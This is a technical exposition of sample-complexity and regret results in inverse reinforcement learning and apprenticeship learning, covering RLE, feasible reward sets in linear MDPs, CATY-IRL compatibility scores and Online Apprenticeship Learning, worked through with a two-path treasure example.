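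These numbers are what the proof requires. RLE might do well with far less data, but the paper contains no experiments to test this. The penalty and the reward rule would also work with a different exploration algorithm, as long as the penalties along every policy's path end up small. Reward-free UCRL is a natural candidate because it has no pilot stage, but Zhao and colleagues do not analyse that combination.

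### The price of ignoring the expert

RLE ignores the expert's behavior while it explores. This wastes little if the goal is to recover the whole feasible set. RLE takes the risky path in 60% of its episodes whatever the expert prefers. The expert's choice determines whether $1/p$ is an upper or a lower limit on the treasure's relative value, but in both cases the learner needs the data from those episodes to estimate $p$.

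A learner that only needs a good policy for one reward from the set can use less data, because it can stop exploring actions that are clearly bad under that reward, as the full version of AceIRL does. However, part of the full version's advantage over the greedy version in experiments came from planning a batch ahead, which a reward-free explorer could also do. Data collected for one reward may also be of little use for another.

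RLE ignores the expert, but its procedure is simpler than AceIRL's. RLE computes the exploratory policy once, whereas AceIRL picks a reward and solves a new optimisation problem after every batch.

The estimate of the dynamics doesn't depend on the expert, so the learner could also explore before anyone has found an expert, or reuse the same transitions for several experts. If the expert is deterministic, the learner then needs only one answer from the expert for each reachable pair of state and step, at most 50 in the example. In the published procedure, the learner asks at every step of every main episode, which at $\varepsilon=0.1$ would mean about 125 million answers, nearly all of them repetitions.

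### Is it harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that inverse reinforcement learning is "not much harder than standard RL" in a certain sense. The table compares the rates, again without constants and logarithms. The last two columns give multiples of the data needed to learn a good policy for one known reward. They show how the rates grow but should not be read as predictions, especially since the lower bound formally requires at least 130 states.

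| Task | Episodes | $H=5$, $S=10$, $A=4$ | $H=20$, $S=41$, $A=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy for one known reward | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Good policy for any later reward | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 | 41 |
| All feasible rewards, lower bound | $H^3SA\min(S,A)/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 | 4 |
| All feasible rewards, RLE | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | 50 | 820 |

In the worst case, describing all feasible rewards is harder than learning a policy for a single known reward. The lower bound has an extra factor of $\min(S,A)$, and RLE's upper bound has an extra factor of $HS$. The claim is more accurate when the comparison is with reward-free exploration, because RLE's rate is only $H$ times the best rate for that problem. It is also more accurate if the user fixes a moderate list of $V$ and $A$ in advance, because the factor of $S$ then shrinks to a logarithm and RLE's rate is about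 $H$ times that of the single-reward problem.

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces a usable policy, RLE produces a rule for generating rewards. The user still has to choose a $V$ and an $A$, and neither the exploration nor the expert's answers can determine that choice.

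## What happens when there are too many states to visit?

Every bound for the feasible set so far grows with the number of states, usually with its square. That is tolerable in a grid of 41 squares, but a robot with a camera has far more possible states than it could ever visit, and if positions are continuous, S is infinite. Ordinary reinforcement learning methods handle this by assuming that the environment has some simple structure, so that experience in one state carries over to others. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proves that a standard assumption of this kind is not enough for estimating the feasible set, and proposes a different target.

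### Linear environments

The assumption is that the environment is a linear MDP. Each state-action pair has $d$ known numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and both the dynamics and the reward are linear in them:

$$P_h(s'|s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\qquad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle.$$

The learner knows $\phi$ but not $\mu_h$ or the weights $\theta_h$.

Suppose the start state offers a thousand paths instead of two, each a known mix of rock and bog. Pure rock leads to the treasure with probability 0.9 and pure bog with probability 0.1. A path that is 30% rock then leads to the treasure with probability $p=0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1=0.34$. A learner that has studied two of the paths can work out $p$ for the other 998.

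For any value function $V$, the expected value of the next state is also linear, because

$$\sum_{s'}P_h(s'|s,a)V(s')=\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle\quad\text{with}\quad w=\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s').$$

The Q-function of every policy is therefore also linear in the features, so ordinary reinforcement learning in a linear MDP can succeed with an amount of data that depends on $d$ and not on $S$.

### One state can change the whole set

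The counterexample of Lazzati and colleagues has one step, S equally likely start states and two actions. Its single feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. A linear reward therefore equals the same value $\theta$ for the first action in every state, and 0 for the second.

If the expert always takes the first action, every $\theta\ge0$ is feasible. If it takes the second action in just one state, that state requires $\theta\le0$ while the others still require $\theta\ge0$, so only $\theta=0$ is feasible. With rewards up to 1, these two feasible sets are a distance of 1 apart, however large S is. To tell them apart, the learner has to find the one state where the expert acts differently, with no information about which state it is. This takes on the order of S expert queries, even if the learner can query any state and always gets a correct answer.

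*Reward Compatibility*, the journal-length treatment from 2025, puts the minimum at exactly S queries. This is slightly too high for a learner that picks states at random, since querying 90% of the states is enough here when $\delta=0.1$. Both counts grow linearly with S.

The second expert may seem odd, because it takes the same action in all states but one, yet the only reward that explains it is zero, which makes it indifferent between the actions. Three features are enough to give both experts strict preferences. Suppose the states are evenly spaced around a circle at angles $t_s$, and the first action has features $(\cos t_s,\sin t_s,1)/\sqrt2$ while the second has zeros. With weights $(0,0,1)$, the first action is better everywhere. With weights $(-\cos t_i,-\sin t_i,c)$ and $c$ just below 1, it is worse in state $i$ and better in all the others. The learner still has to search nearly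 all the states.

The environment in the counterexample lasts one step, so there are no dynamics to learn and exploration cannot help. The difficulty comes from requiring exact optimality when the expert's policy is unknown. Linearity restricts the dynamics and the reward, but the learner still doesn't know what the expert does in states where nobody has observed it. Under exact optimality, a single unseen action can change the whole set.

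Lazzati and colleagues show that if the learner knows the expert's full policy, including which states the expert visits, about $H^5d(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ episodes of reward-free exploration are enough to estimate the feasible set. This bound does not depend directly on the number of states. But knowing all of the expert's choices is a strong assumption when the state space is huge.

They also try assuming smoothness. This helps if the features of the expert's chosen action change little between neighbouring states, because the learner can then ask the expert about a fine enough grid of states and infer the rest. How fine the grid must be depends on the smallest difference between the features of two actions, which can be arbitrarily small in a continuous space. Assuming only that features change little between neighbouring states doesn't help, since in the counterexample they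 don't change at all.

With linear rewards, the feasible set can also contain only the zero reward. Lazzati and colleagues claim that this happens if, at every step, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions it avoids. This condition is not sufficient, because it compares actions across different states. Suppose there is one feature, with values 0.2 for the expert's action and 0.1 for the alternative in one state, and 0.9 and 0.8 in another. No threshold separates $\{0.2,0.9\}$ from $\{0.1,0.8\}$, but any positive weight explains the expert's choices. The correct test uses the differences within each state, $\phi(s,a^E)-\phi(s,a)$, where $a^E$ is the expert's action. A weight vector is feasible at a step if its inner product with every such difference is nonnegative. The impossibility result doesn't rely on the faulty claim.

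### Scoring rewards instead of accepting or rejecting them

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with a score. Let $J^*(r)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can collect under $r$ from the start, and $J^E(r)$ what the expert collects. The score is

$$\overline{\mathcal C}(r)=J^*(r)-J^E(r),$$

the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal if $r$ is the reward. They call it "(non)compatibility", because lower is better. It is zero for feasible rewards and positive for all others. (Here the expert only has to be optimal from the start, so states that it never visits impose no condition of their own.)

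In the two-path example with $p=0.1$, the expert takes the safe path and collects $r_C$, while the best policy collects the larger of $r_C$ and $0.1\,r_T$.

| Value of C | Value of T | $J^*$ | $J^E$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first of the three rewards is feasible. The feasible set excludes the other two without distinguishing between them, although the expert would lose only 0.05 under one and half of the attainable reward under the other.

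The score also removes the problem in the counterexample. If $\theta=1$, the expert that deviates in one state loses 1 with probability $1/S$, so its score is $1/S$, while the other expert's score is 0. With a thousand states, a learner that never finds the odd state misjudges the score by 0.001. However, the learner accepts rewards with scores up to some threshold $\Delta$, and these form a larger set than the feasible one.

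Scores are only comparable between rewards on the same scale. Dividing the last reward in the table by 20 gives 0.05 for C and 1 for T. The preferences are unchanged, but the score drops from 1 to 0.05. Lazzati and colleagues also consider the ratio $J^E/J^*$, which doesn't depend on scale but changes when a constant is added to the reward. They show that no useful measure based only on $J^E$ and $J^*$ is unaffected by both rescaling and adding a constant. Dividing the score by the gap between the best and the worst policy, as in the normalized regret of Lindner and colleagues, would make it unaffected by both. But with only two paths, the expert's path is either the best or the worst, so every infeasible reward would score 1.

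### CATY-IRL

The CATY-IRL algorithm (short for "CompATibility for IRL") computes these scores. It needs a fixed set of expert trajectories and online access to the environment.

1. The learner explores without a reward. In a tabular environment, where it keeps separate statistics for every state, it uses an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues. In a linear MDP it uses RFLin, by Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022). The expert's trajectories play no part in this step.
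2. Someone proposes a reward $r$. The learner adds up the reward that $r$ assigns to each expert trajectory and takes the average, which estimates $J^E(r)$.
3. It plans for $r$ using the exploration data, which gives an estimate of $J^*(r)$.
4. It subtracts the first estimate from the second and accepts $r$ if the difference is at most a threshold $\eta$.

The last three steps can be repeated for any number of candidates without new data.

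Suppose 13 of 100 walks on the risky path reached the treasure, so the learner estimates $p$ as 0.13. One demonstration is enough to know that the expert collects $r_C$. For a reward of 1 for C and 9 for T, the estimated score is $0.13\times9-1=0.17$. The true score is 0, because the risky path is really worth only 0.9. With $\eta=0$, the learner would reject this reward even though it is feasible.

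The choice of $\eta$ determines which kind of mistake the learner makes. Suppose all estimated scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the true scores. With $\eta=\Delta+\varepsilon$, the learner accepts every reward whose true score is at most $\Delta$, and none whose true score is above $\Delta+2\varepsilon$. With $\eta=\Delta-\varepsilon$, it accepts no reward whose true score is above $\Delta$, but it may reject some between $\Delta-2\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$.

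### How much data it needs

The table shows how much data is enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to keep the error in the score at most $\varepsilon$ for all candidate rewards simultaneously. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the dynamics may change from step to step.

| Setting | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | $H^3SA\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
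| Tabular, linear rewards | $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,(S+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP | $H^3d\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^5d\,(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Tabular, short list of $N$ rewards | $H^2\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\,N\log(N/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ |

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of expert trajectories needed for a single reward, since an episode's total reward lies between $-H$ and $H$. To cover all rewards at once, *Reward Compatibility* uses the fact that the error is linear in $r$, so the worst reward is one whose entries are all 1 or −1. There are $2^{SAH}$ such rewards, and the logarithm of that number gives the factor $HSA$.

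With 20 steps, 41 states, 4 actions, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, covering every reward takes about 7.3 million expert trajectories, while covering nine fixed candidates takes about 19,000. The published constants are four times smaller because the proof treats the total as having a range of $H$ instead of $2H$. For linear rewards, the proof repeats the argument with a cube of weights, which doesn't quite work because a corner of the cube can represent rewards as large as $d$. Using a finite grid of permitted rewards instead gives the same rate.

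The tabular exploration bound has two factors of $S$, the number of states. One comes from the number of state-action pairs to explore, and the other from the set of value functions for which the estimated dynamics must be accurate. In a linear MDP, the feature dimension $d$ replaces both factors.

The learner no longer estimates each pair separately. It fits the $d$ numbers in $w$ by regression on all the transitions it has seen at a given step. Its uncertainty about a pair is proportional to

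$$\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad\Lambda_h=I+\sum_{k}\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)\,\phi(s_h^k,a_h^k)^\top,$$

where $k$ runs over the episodes played. If every pair has a feature of its own, this equals $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ after $n$ visits, much as in the tabular case. If pairs share features, it also shrinks for pairs the learner has never tried, like the 998 unexplored paths.

The value functions are also simpler. An optimal value function has the form $V(s)=\max_a\langle\phi(s,a),w\rangle$, so $d$ weights determine it regardless of the number of states. The logarithm of the size of a grid that covers all such functions is therefore of order $d$ instead of $S$.

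Ignoring constants, the linear rate is an improvement only if $d$ is below $S\sqrt A/H$. This threshold is about 4 features for the 41-state example and 100,000 for a million states with the same $A$ and $H$.

The stated rate also omits a term of order $H^6d^{9/2}/\varepsilon$, which is negligible only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. With $H=20$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this term is roughly $2\times10^{13}$ episodes before counting its logarithmic factors, about 630 times as large as the main term. So independence from S doesn't make the guarantee practical. Lazzati and colleagues report no experiments, and they concede that linear MDPs are too restrictive for most real applications.

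For a short list of candidates, CATY-IRL explores separately for each one. This takes fewer episodes as long as $N\log(N/\delta)\le S+\log(1/\delta)$. With 41 states and $\delta=0.1$, that allows up to nine candidates. For longer lists, Li and colleagues' method for rewards fixed in advance should do better, because it explores once for the whole list.

*Reward Compatibility* points out that the same approach works in any class of environments where a reward-free exploration algorithm exists and a moderate number of trajectories is enough to evaluate the expert under every candidate reward.

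If the learner cannot explore at all, some scores are out of reach. Suppose the available data contain only walks on the safe path. With 1 for C and 5 for T, the score could be anything from 0, if the risky path never reaches the treasure, to 4, if it always does. An offline version of the algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, therefore reports the best and worst scores that the data allow. A reward whose worst score is zero is certainly feasible, and one whose best score is positive certainly isn't. (The paper prints the corresponding inclusions between sets the wrong way round.)

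### One exploration phase for two problems

Lazzati and colleagues prove that scoring all rewards to within $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)$$

episodes in the worst tabular environment. CATY-IRL matches this up to logarithms. Since it explores without looking at the demonstrations, using them to guide exploration cannot improve the worst-case rate.

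A similar construction gives the same lower bound for reward-free exploration. The best previous lower bound had $S/H$ in place of $S$, which made it a factor of $H$ smaller than the amount of data the best algorithms used. The new bound closes this gap, so the rate of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ achieved by Ménard and colleagues and by Li and colleagues is optimal up to logarithms. It also confirms that a learner preparing for every possible reward needs about $S$ times as much data as one that knows its reward from the start.

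The two problems are closely related. Once the expert's value is known, scoring a reward requires only the best value under that reward, which a planner can compute from reward-free data. Because these are values of actual policies, whose step-by-step variances add up favourably, CATY-IRL avoids the extra factor of H in the bound for RLE.

Lazzati and colleagues generalise this to objective-free exploration, in which the learner is given an unknown environment and a class of possible tasks. It must collect data with which it can later solve any task in the class to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Reward-free exploration is enough for the class that contains ordinary reinforcement learning and reward scoring. They also name two other candidate tasks, one of which is imitating an expert whose states are visible but whose actions are not. The best way to explore for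 broader classes is an open problem.

### Experts who make mistakes

Human experts are rarely optimal. *Reward Compatibility* allows for this by assuming that the expert's shortfall under its true reward lies in a known range $[L,U]$. A reward's score is then the distance from the shortfall it implies to this range. In the two-path example with a range from 0.2 to 0.5, a reward of 1 for C and 14 for T implies a shortfall of 0.4, so its score is 0. The zero reward implies no shortfall and scores 0.2, so a positive $L$ rules out the trivial explanation.

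CATY-IRL needs only one extra line of arithmetic for this. Its bounds don't change, because any error in the estimated shortfall causes at most an equal error in the shortfall's distance from the range.

*Reward Compatibility* uses the same counterexample to extend the impossibility result to such experts, but the extended result is much weaker. With $L=0$, $U=0.1$ and a thousand states, the feasible values of $\theta$ run from −0.1 to 1 for the expert that always takes the first action, and from −0.1001 to 1 for the expert that deviates in one state. The learner has to tell the two apart only if the required accuracy is about 0.0001. The theorem holds because its definition of success covers arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. At a fixed accuracy and with an ordinary distance between rewards, the proof doesn't show that the learner needs more data as $S$ grows. In this example, the feasible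 set barely changes between the two experts once even a small shortfall is tolerated, which supports the view that exact optimality was the problem.

Several imperfect demonstrators can together reveal more about the reward than one good one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) sets a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. If $p=0.1$ and C is worth 1, a demonstrator that takes the safe path and falls short by at most 0.2 shows that T is worth at most 12. Another that takes the risky path and falls short by at most 0.5 shows that T is worth at least 5. An optimal expert on the safe path would show only that T is worth at most 10.

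Kim and colleagues' most useful result for data collection is a condition that guarantees a new demonstrator will shrink the set. They scale rewards so that all entries are nonnegative and sum to 1. Let $m$ be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and $\alpha$ the share of its time that the new one spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's declared limit is below $\alpha/m$, because this removes the reward that equals $1/m$ on each of the $m$ visited pairs and 0 elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under that reward, but the new one falls short by $\alpha/m$, which exceeds its limit.

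With 50 visited pairs and a new demonstrator that spends 30% of its time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.006. So a demonstrator that goes where others haven't is valuable if we know fairly precisely how good it is. A limit that is too loose excludes few rewards, but tightening it too much can exclude the true one. Kim and colleagues also show that the feasible set of an optimal policy can be recovered from demonstrators with enough coverage, even if none of them is close to optimal. Their theory assumes that the dynamics and the demonstrators' occupancy measures are known, so it doesn't cover how much exploration is needed.

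### Checking rewards without listing them

CATY-IRL can test a reward that someone proposes, but it cannot produce one. The explicit formula for the feasible set, by contrast, lets a user choose any $V$ and $A$ and get a reward that explains the expert. CATY-IRL therefore suits an engineer who has a few hypotheses about what the expert wants, but is much less useful to one who has none.

A standard optimiser can still guide the search by following the slope of the score, which is convex because $J^*(r)$ is a maximum of linear functions of $r$ and $J^E(r)$ is linear. But the zero reward already has the lowest possible score. The user must therefore add a criterion for choosing among rewards, such as a large margin between the expert and the alternatives, even though the feasible set was meant to postpone that choice.

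A low score also doesn't make a reward safe to optimise. The reward with 1 for C and 10.5 for T scores only 0.05, but a planner that maximises it takes the risky path, which may be much worse than the expert's. Even a score of zero isn't enough, because the zero reward scores zero and makes every policy optimal.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Even a learner that knows the environment and the expert's policy exactly cannot output a single reward guaranteed to give every policy nearly its true value. This is consistent with the guarantees of Zhao and colleagues, who bound the same kind of error, because their bound compares the true and estimated rewards for the same $V$ and $A$. It therefore helps a planner only if the user happens to pick the $V$ and $A$ of the expert's true reward.

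A learned reward is safe to optimise if every policy that is nearly optimal for it has almost the same occupancy measure as the expert, and therefore almost the same value under the true reward. Many imitation methods try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly.

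## How is regret defined when the reward is unknown, and how is it bounded?

Ordinary regret is the learner's total shortfall against the optimal policy, but the optimal policy is undefined without a reward function. In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) therefore compare the learner with the expert, using the cost function under which the learner does worst relative to the expert.

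A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so good policies have low totals. Let $\mathcal C$ be the class of all cost functions whose entries $c_h(s,a)$ lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner plays the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ in $K$ episodes. The apprenticeship regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1;c)-V_1^{\pi^E}(s_1;c)\Big].$$

The maximum stands outside the sum, so a single cost function has to apply to all K episodes.

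### What the worst cost looks like

Write $\langle c,d\rangle$ for the sum of $c_h(s,a)\,d_h(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and $d^k$ and $d^E$ for the occupancy measures of $\pi_k$ and the expert. The regret is then the maximum of $\langle c,\sum_k(d^k-d^E)\rangle$. The cost that attains it charges 1 wherever the learner's policies go more often than the expert's, and 0 everywhere else. So the regret counts excess visits. Divided by K, it equals the total variation distance between the learner's average occupancy measure and the expert's, added up over the steps. (Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

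In the two-path example, where the expert takes the safe path, a learner that takes the risky path errs at both steps. Each walk adds 2 to its regret, the maximum for a two-step episode, so a hundred walks add 200. In the earlier calculation with the true rewards, the same hundred walks added only 50 on average, or 10 after dividing the rewards by 5 to fit the range from 0 to 1.

Because the same cost has to apply to every episode, mistakes in different episodes can cancel. If the expert takes each of two paths half the time, a learner that alternates between them has no regret after any even number of episodes, even though it never follows the expert's policy.

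The regret is never negative because the class of costs includes one that is zero everywhere, so no policy does better than the expert's in the worst case. Shani and colleagues use this to show that regret against the expert equals regret against the best solution of the optimisation problem.

### When mistakes during learning are costly

Earlier theory of apprenticeship learning mostly assumed a known environment and counted the rounds of computation an algorithm needs to find a good policy. Shani and colleagues instead focus on how the learner behaves while it is learning. Their example is a car that learns on real roads, where every bad drive has consequences.

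Suppose episodes last 10 steps. One learner behaves as differently from the expert as possible for 1,000 episodes, with a regret of 10 per episode, and perfectly after that. Another has a regret of 0.1 per episode for 10,000 episodes and is then perfect too. If the target is a perfect policy, the first learner has a tenth of the second's sample complexity but ten times its total regret (10,000 compared with 1,000). Sample complexity is the more useful measure for a learner in a simulator, while regret is more useful for one on a real road.

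Low regret still does not rule out rare disasters. Each episode adds at most H (here 10) to the regret, so a crash that destroys the car adds no more than a hundred episodes that each fall short by 0.1.

### A game between a policy and a cost

Apprenticeship learning looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\langle c,\,d^\pi-d^E\rangle.$$

This is a zero-sum game in which a policy player tries to minimize the shortfall and a cost player tries to maximize it. The objective is linear in the cost and in the occupancy measure, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies and it doesn't matter which player moves first.

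The approach began with *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of each feature, and they determine the policy's value under any weights.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
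3. Stop if this margin is at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

At the end, some mixture of the policies on the list almost matches the expert's feature expectations. This takes at most on the order of $k/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, made the game explicit and reduced the dependence on the number of features $k$ from $k\ln k$ to $\ln k$, which is about 4 instead of 266 for the 64 features of Abbeel and Ng's gridworld. Their cost player keeps one weight per feature and, after each round, shifts weight towards the features on which the learner does worse than the expert. The policy player responds with a near-optimal policy for the new weights. The algorithm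 returns an equal mixture of all these policies.

Syed and Schapire's weights are never negative, so the user has to say in advance whether each feature is good or bad, but the learner can then beat the expert. In a driving simulation, one expert drove as fast as possible and had 1.1 collisions per second. A learner using Abbeel and Ng's method copied both the speed and the collisions, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road. Abbeel and Ng's learner did the same, while Syed and Schapire's avoided every collision. This advantage disappears if the list of features also includes the negative of each one, because some weights then penalise every deviation from the expert. The class $\mathcal C$ of Shani and colleagues has the same effect, so a learner with low apprenticeship regret is about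 as good as its expert, even if the expert performs very badly.

Both early methods solve a complete planning problem in every round and assume the dynamics are known. Syed and Schapire sketch an extension to unknown dynamics, in which the learner estimates the dynamics from the expert's trajectories and treats any action the expert rarely tries as a dead end.

### Online Apprenticeship Learning, line by line

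In Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL), both players adjust their strategies slightly after each episode instead of computing a best response. They use forms of mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes a step against the opponent's latest move, with a penalty on large steps. Mirror descent's total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, whatever moves the opponent makes.

The learner starts from $N$ expert trajectories, and $\hat d^E$ records how often they visit each state-action pair at each step. Episode $k$ proceeds as follows.

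1. **Act.** The learner plays one episode with $\pi_k$.
2. **Estimate visits.** It computes the occupancy measure $\hat d^k$ that $\pi_k$ would have if its current estimate $\hat P$ of the dynamics were correct.
3. **Evaluate optimistically.** Working backwards from the last step, it computes

$$Q_h^k(s,a)=\max\Big(0,\;c_h^k(s,a)-b_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^k(s')\Big),$$

where $V_h^k(s)$ is the average of $Q_h^k(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi_k$. The learner knows the costs $c^k$, because the cost player has announced them. Only the dynamics are uncertain. The optimism bonus $b_h(s,a)$ makes rarely tried actions look cheap.

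4. **Update the policy.** The new probability $\pi_h^{k+1}(a|s)$ is proportional to $\pi_h^k(a|s)\,e^{-\eta Q_h^k(s,a)}$, with step size $\eta=\sqrt{2\log A/(H^2K)}$. Expensive actions lose probability, but none drops to zero.
5. **Update the costs.** The cost player adds $\alpha\,\big(\hat d_h^k(s,a)-\hat d_h^E(s,a)\big)$ to each cost, with $\alpha=\sqrt{SA/(2K)}$. Costs rise where the learner goes too often and fall where it goes too rarely. (One equation in the paper's appendix has a minus here, but the plus in the algorithm is correct, because the cost player maximises.)
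6. **Clip.** Any cost above 1 becomes 1, and any below 0 becomes 0.
7. **Update the counts.** The learner adds the episode's transitions to its estimate of the dynamics.

In the two-path example, suppose all costs start at 0.5 and the learner takes each path half the time. Suppose it also already knows that $p=0.1$, so it needs no bonus. For $K=100$, the step sizes are roughly $\eta=0.06$ and $\alpha=0.2$. In the first episode both paths cost 1, so the policy stays the same. The expert always takes the safe path, so the cost player raises the cost of the risky action to 0.6 and lowers the costs of the safe action and item C to 0.4. The treasure's cost rises to 0.51 and the empty field's to 0.59.

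In the second episode, the safe path has a cost of 0.8 and the risky path has a cost of $0.6+0.1\times0.51+0.9\times0.59=1.18$. The update lowers the probability of taking the risky path from 50% to 49.4%. The differences keep growing until the costs reach their limits. After that, the odds of taking the risky path fall by roughly a tenth per episode.

Most of the caution in the algorithm comes from the bonus,

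$$b_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{4H^2S\,\log(9H^2SAK/\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}},$$

where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of earlier visits, or 1 if there were none. With $H=10$, $S=20$, $A=4$, 16 million episodes and $\delta=0.1$, this is about $490/\sqrt n$. An entire episode can cost at most 10, so for at least the first 2,400 visits the action looks free. At the last step, where only a cost of at most 1 remains and the dynamics no longer matter, the formula still makes every action look free for about 240,000 visits. A bonus that shrank towards the end of the episode would avoid that waste.

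Shani and colleagues stress that their learner never has to solve a planning problem. In a small environment with a fixed number of steps, this saves almost no computation, because finding the optimal policy takes the same backward pass as evaluating a policy, with a minimum over actions instead of an average. The saving matters in large environments, where finding an optimal policy takes a long training run. Small policy steps also don't seem essential for low regret, since Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, return to full planning in every round and still bound the same kind of regret.

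### Three sources of regret

The learner's regret splits into the policy player's regret, the cost player's regret and an error from the limited number of demonstrations. For any fixed cost $c$, adding and subtracting terms gives

$$\sum_k\langle c,d^k-d^E\rangle=\sum_k\langle c^k,d^k-d^E\rangle+\sum_k\langle c-c^k,d^k-\hat d^E\rangle+\sum_k\langle c-c^k,\hat d^E-d^E\rangle.$$

- The sum with $c^k$ alone is at most the policy player's regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed policy against the costs $c^1,\dots,c^K$. The expert's policy is one of the candidates.
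- The sum with $d^k-\hat d^E$ is at most the cost player's regret, which compares the costs it chose with the best fixed cost.
- The remaining sum is at most $2K\max_{c}|\langle c,\,d^E-\hat d^E\rangle|$, which depends only on how well the demonstrations represent the expert.

Shani and colleagues obtain the same three terms by a longer argument about repeated games.

**The policy player.** Suppose first that the learner knows the dynamics, so that its Q-functions are exact. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) writes out the calculation for this case. In each state at each step, mirror descent has a regret of at most

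$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E,\pi_1)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KH^2}{2},$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the expert's action probabilities are from the learner's initial ones. If the learner starts by choosing actions at random, the divergence is at most $\log A$. Adding up the H steps along the expert's path and using the step size above gives a total of $H^2\sqrt{2K\log A}$. This does not depend on the number of states.

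Unknown dynamics make the regret larger. After $n$ visits to a state-action pair, the bonus must cover an error of order $H\sqrt{S/n}$. Over $n$ visits, these errors add up to about $2H\sqrt{Sn}$. The learner makes $K$ visits at each step, and the sum is largest when they are spread evenly over the $SA$ pairs, which gives a total of order $H\sqrt{S}\cdot\sqrt{SAK}$. Summed over the $H$ steps, the policy player's regret is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$.

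The cost player runs mirror descent separately on each of the $HSA$ costs. Its regret on a single cost is at most $1/\alpha$ plus $\alpha/2$ times the sum over episodes of $(\hat d_h^k-\hat d_h^E)^2$. Most of these differences are tiny because the occupancy measures sum to 1 at each step, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$, less than the policy player's. Because the occupancy measures are estimated, errors in the dynamics again add a term of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}$.

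For one fixed cost function, the average cost over $N$ demonstrated expert trajectories differs from the expert's true value by about $H/\sqrt N$. To cover all cost functions, Shani and colleagues bound the error for the $2^{HSA}$ functions whose entries are all 0 or 1, as in the analysis of CATY-IRL, and the error grows to $\sqrt{H^3SA/N}$. The regret bound includes this error once for each of the $K$ episodes.

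Together, these bounds prove their theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3SAK^2}{N}}.$$

### How much practice and how many demonstrations

Take $H=10$, $S=20$ and $A=4$, and ignore constants and logarithms. Dividing the bound by K gives the average shortfall per episode, which can be at most 10:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.6\times10^7}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{80{,}000}{N}}.$$

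The learner needs about 16 million episodes to reduce the interaction term to 1, and 80,000 expert trajectories to reduce the demonstration term to 1. The bound on the average shortfall is then 2. Reducing it to 1 would require four times as many episodes and trajectories. With fewer than 160,000 episodes or 800 trajectories, the bound is above 10 and guarantees nothing.

The terms are equal when $N=K/(HS)$, which in this example is one demonstration for every 200 episodes of practice. Shani and colleagues suggest letting N grow in proportion to K, which keeps the whole bound of order $\sqrt K$.

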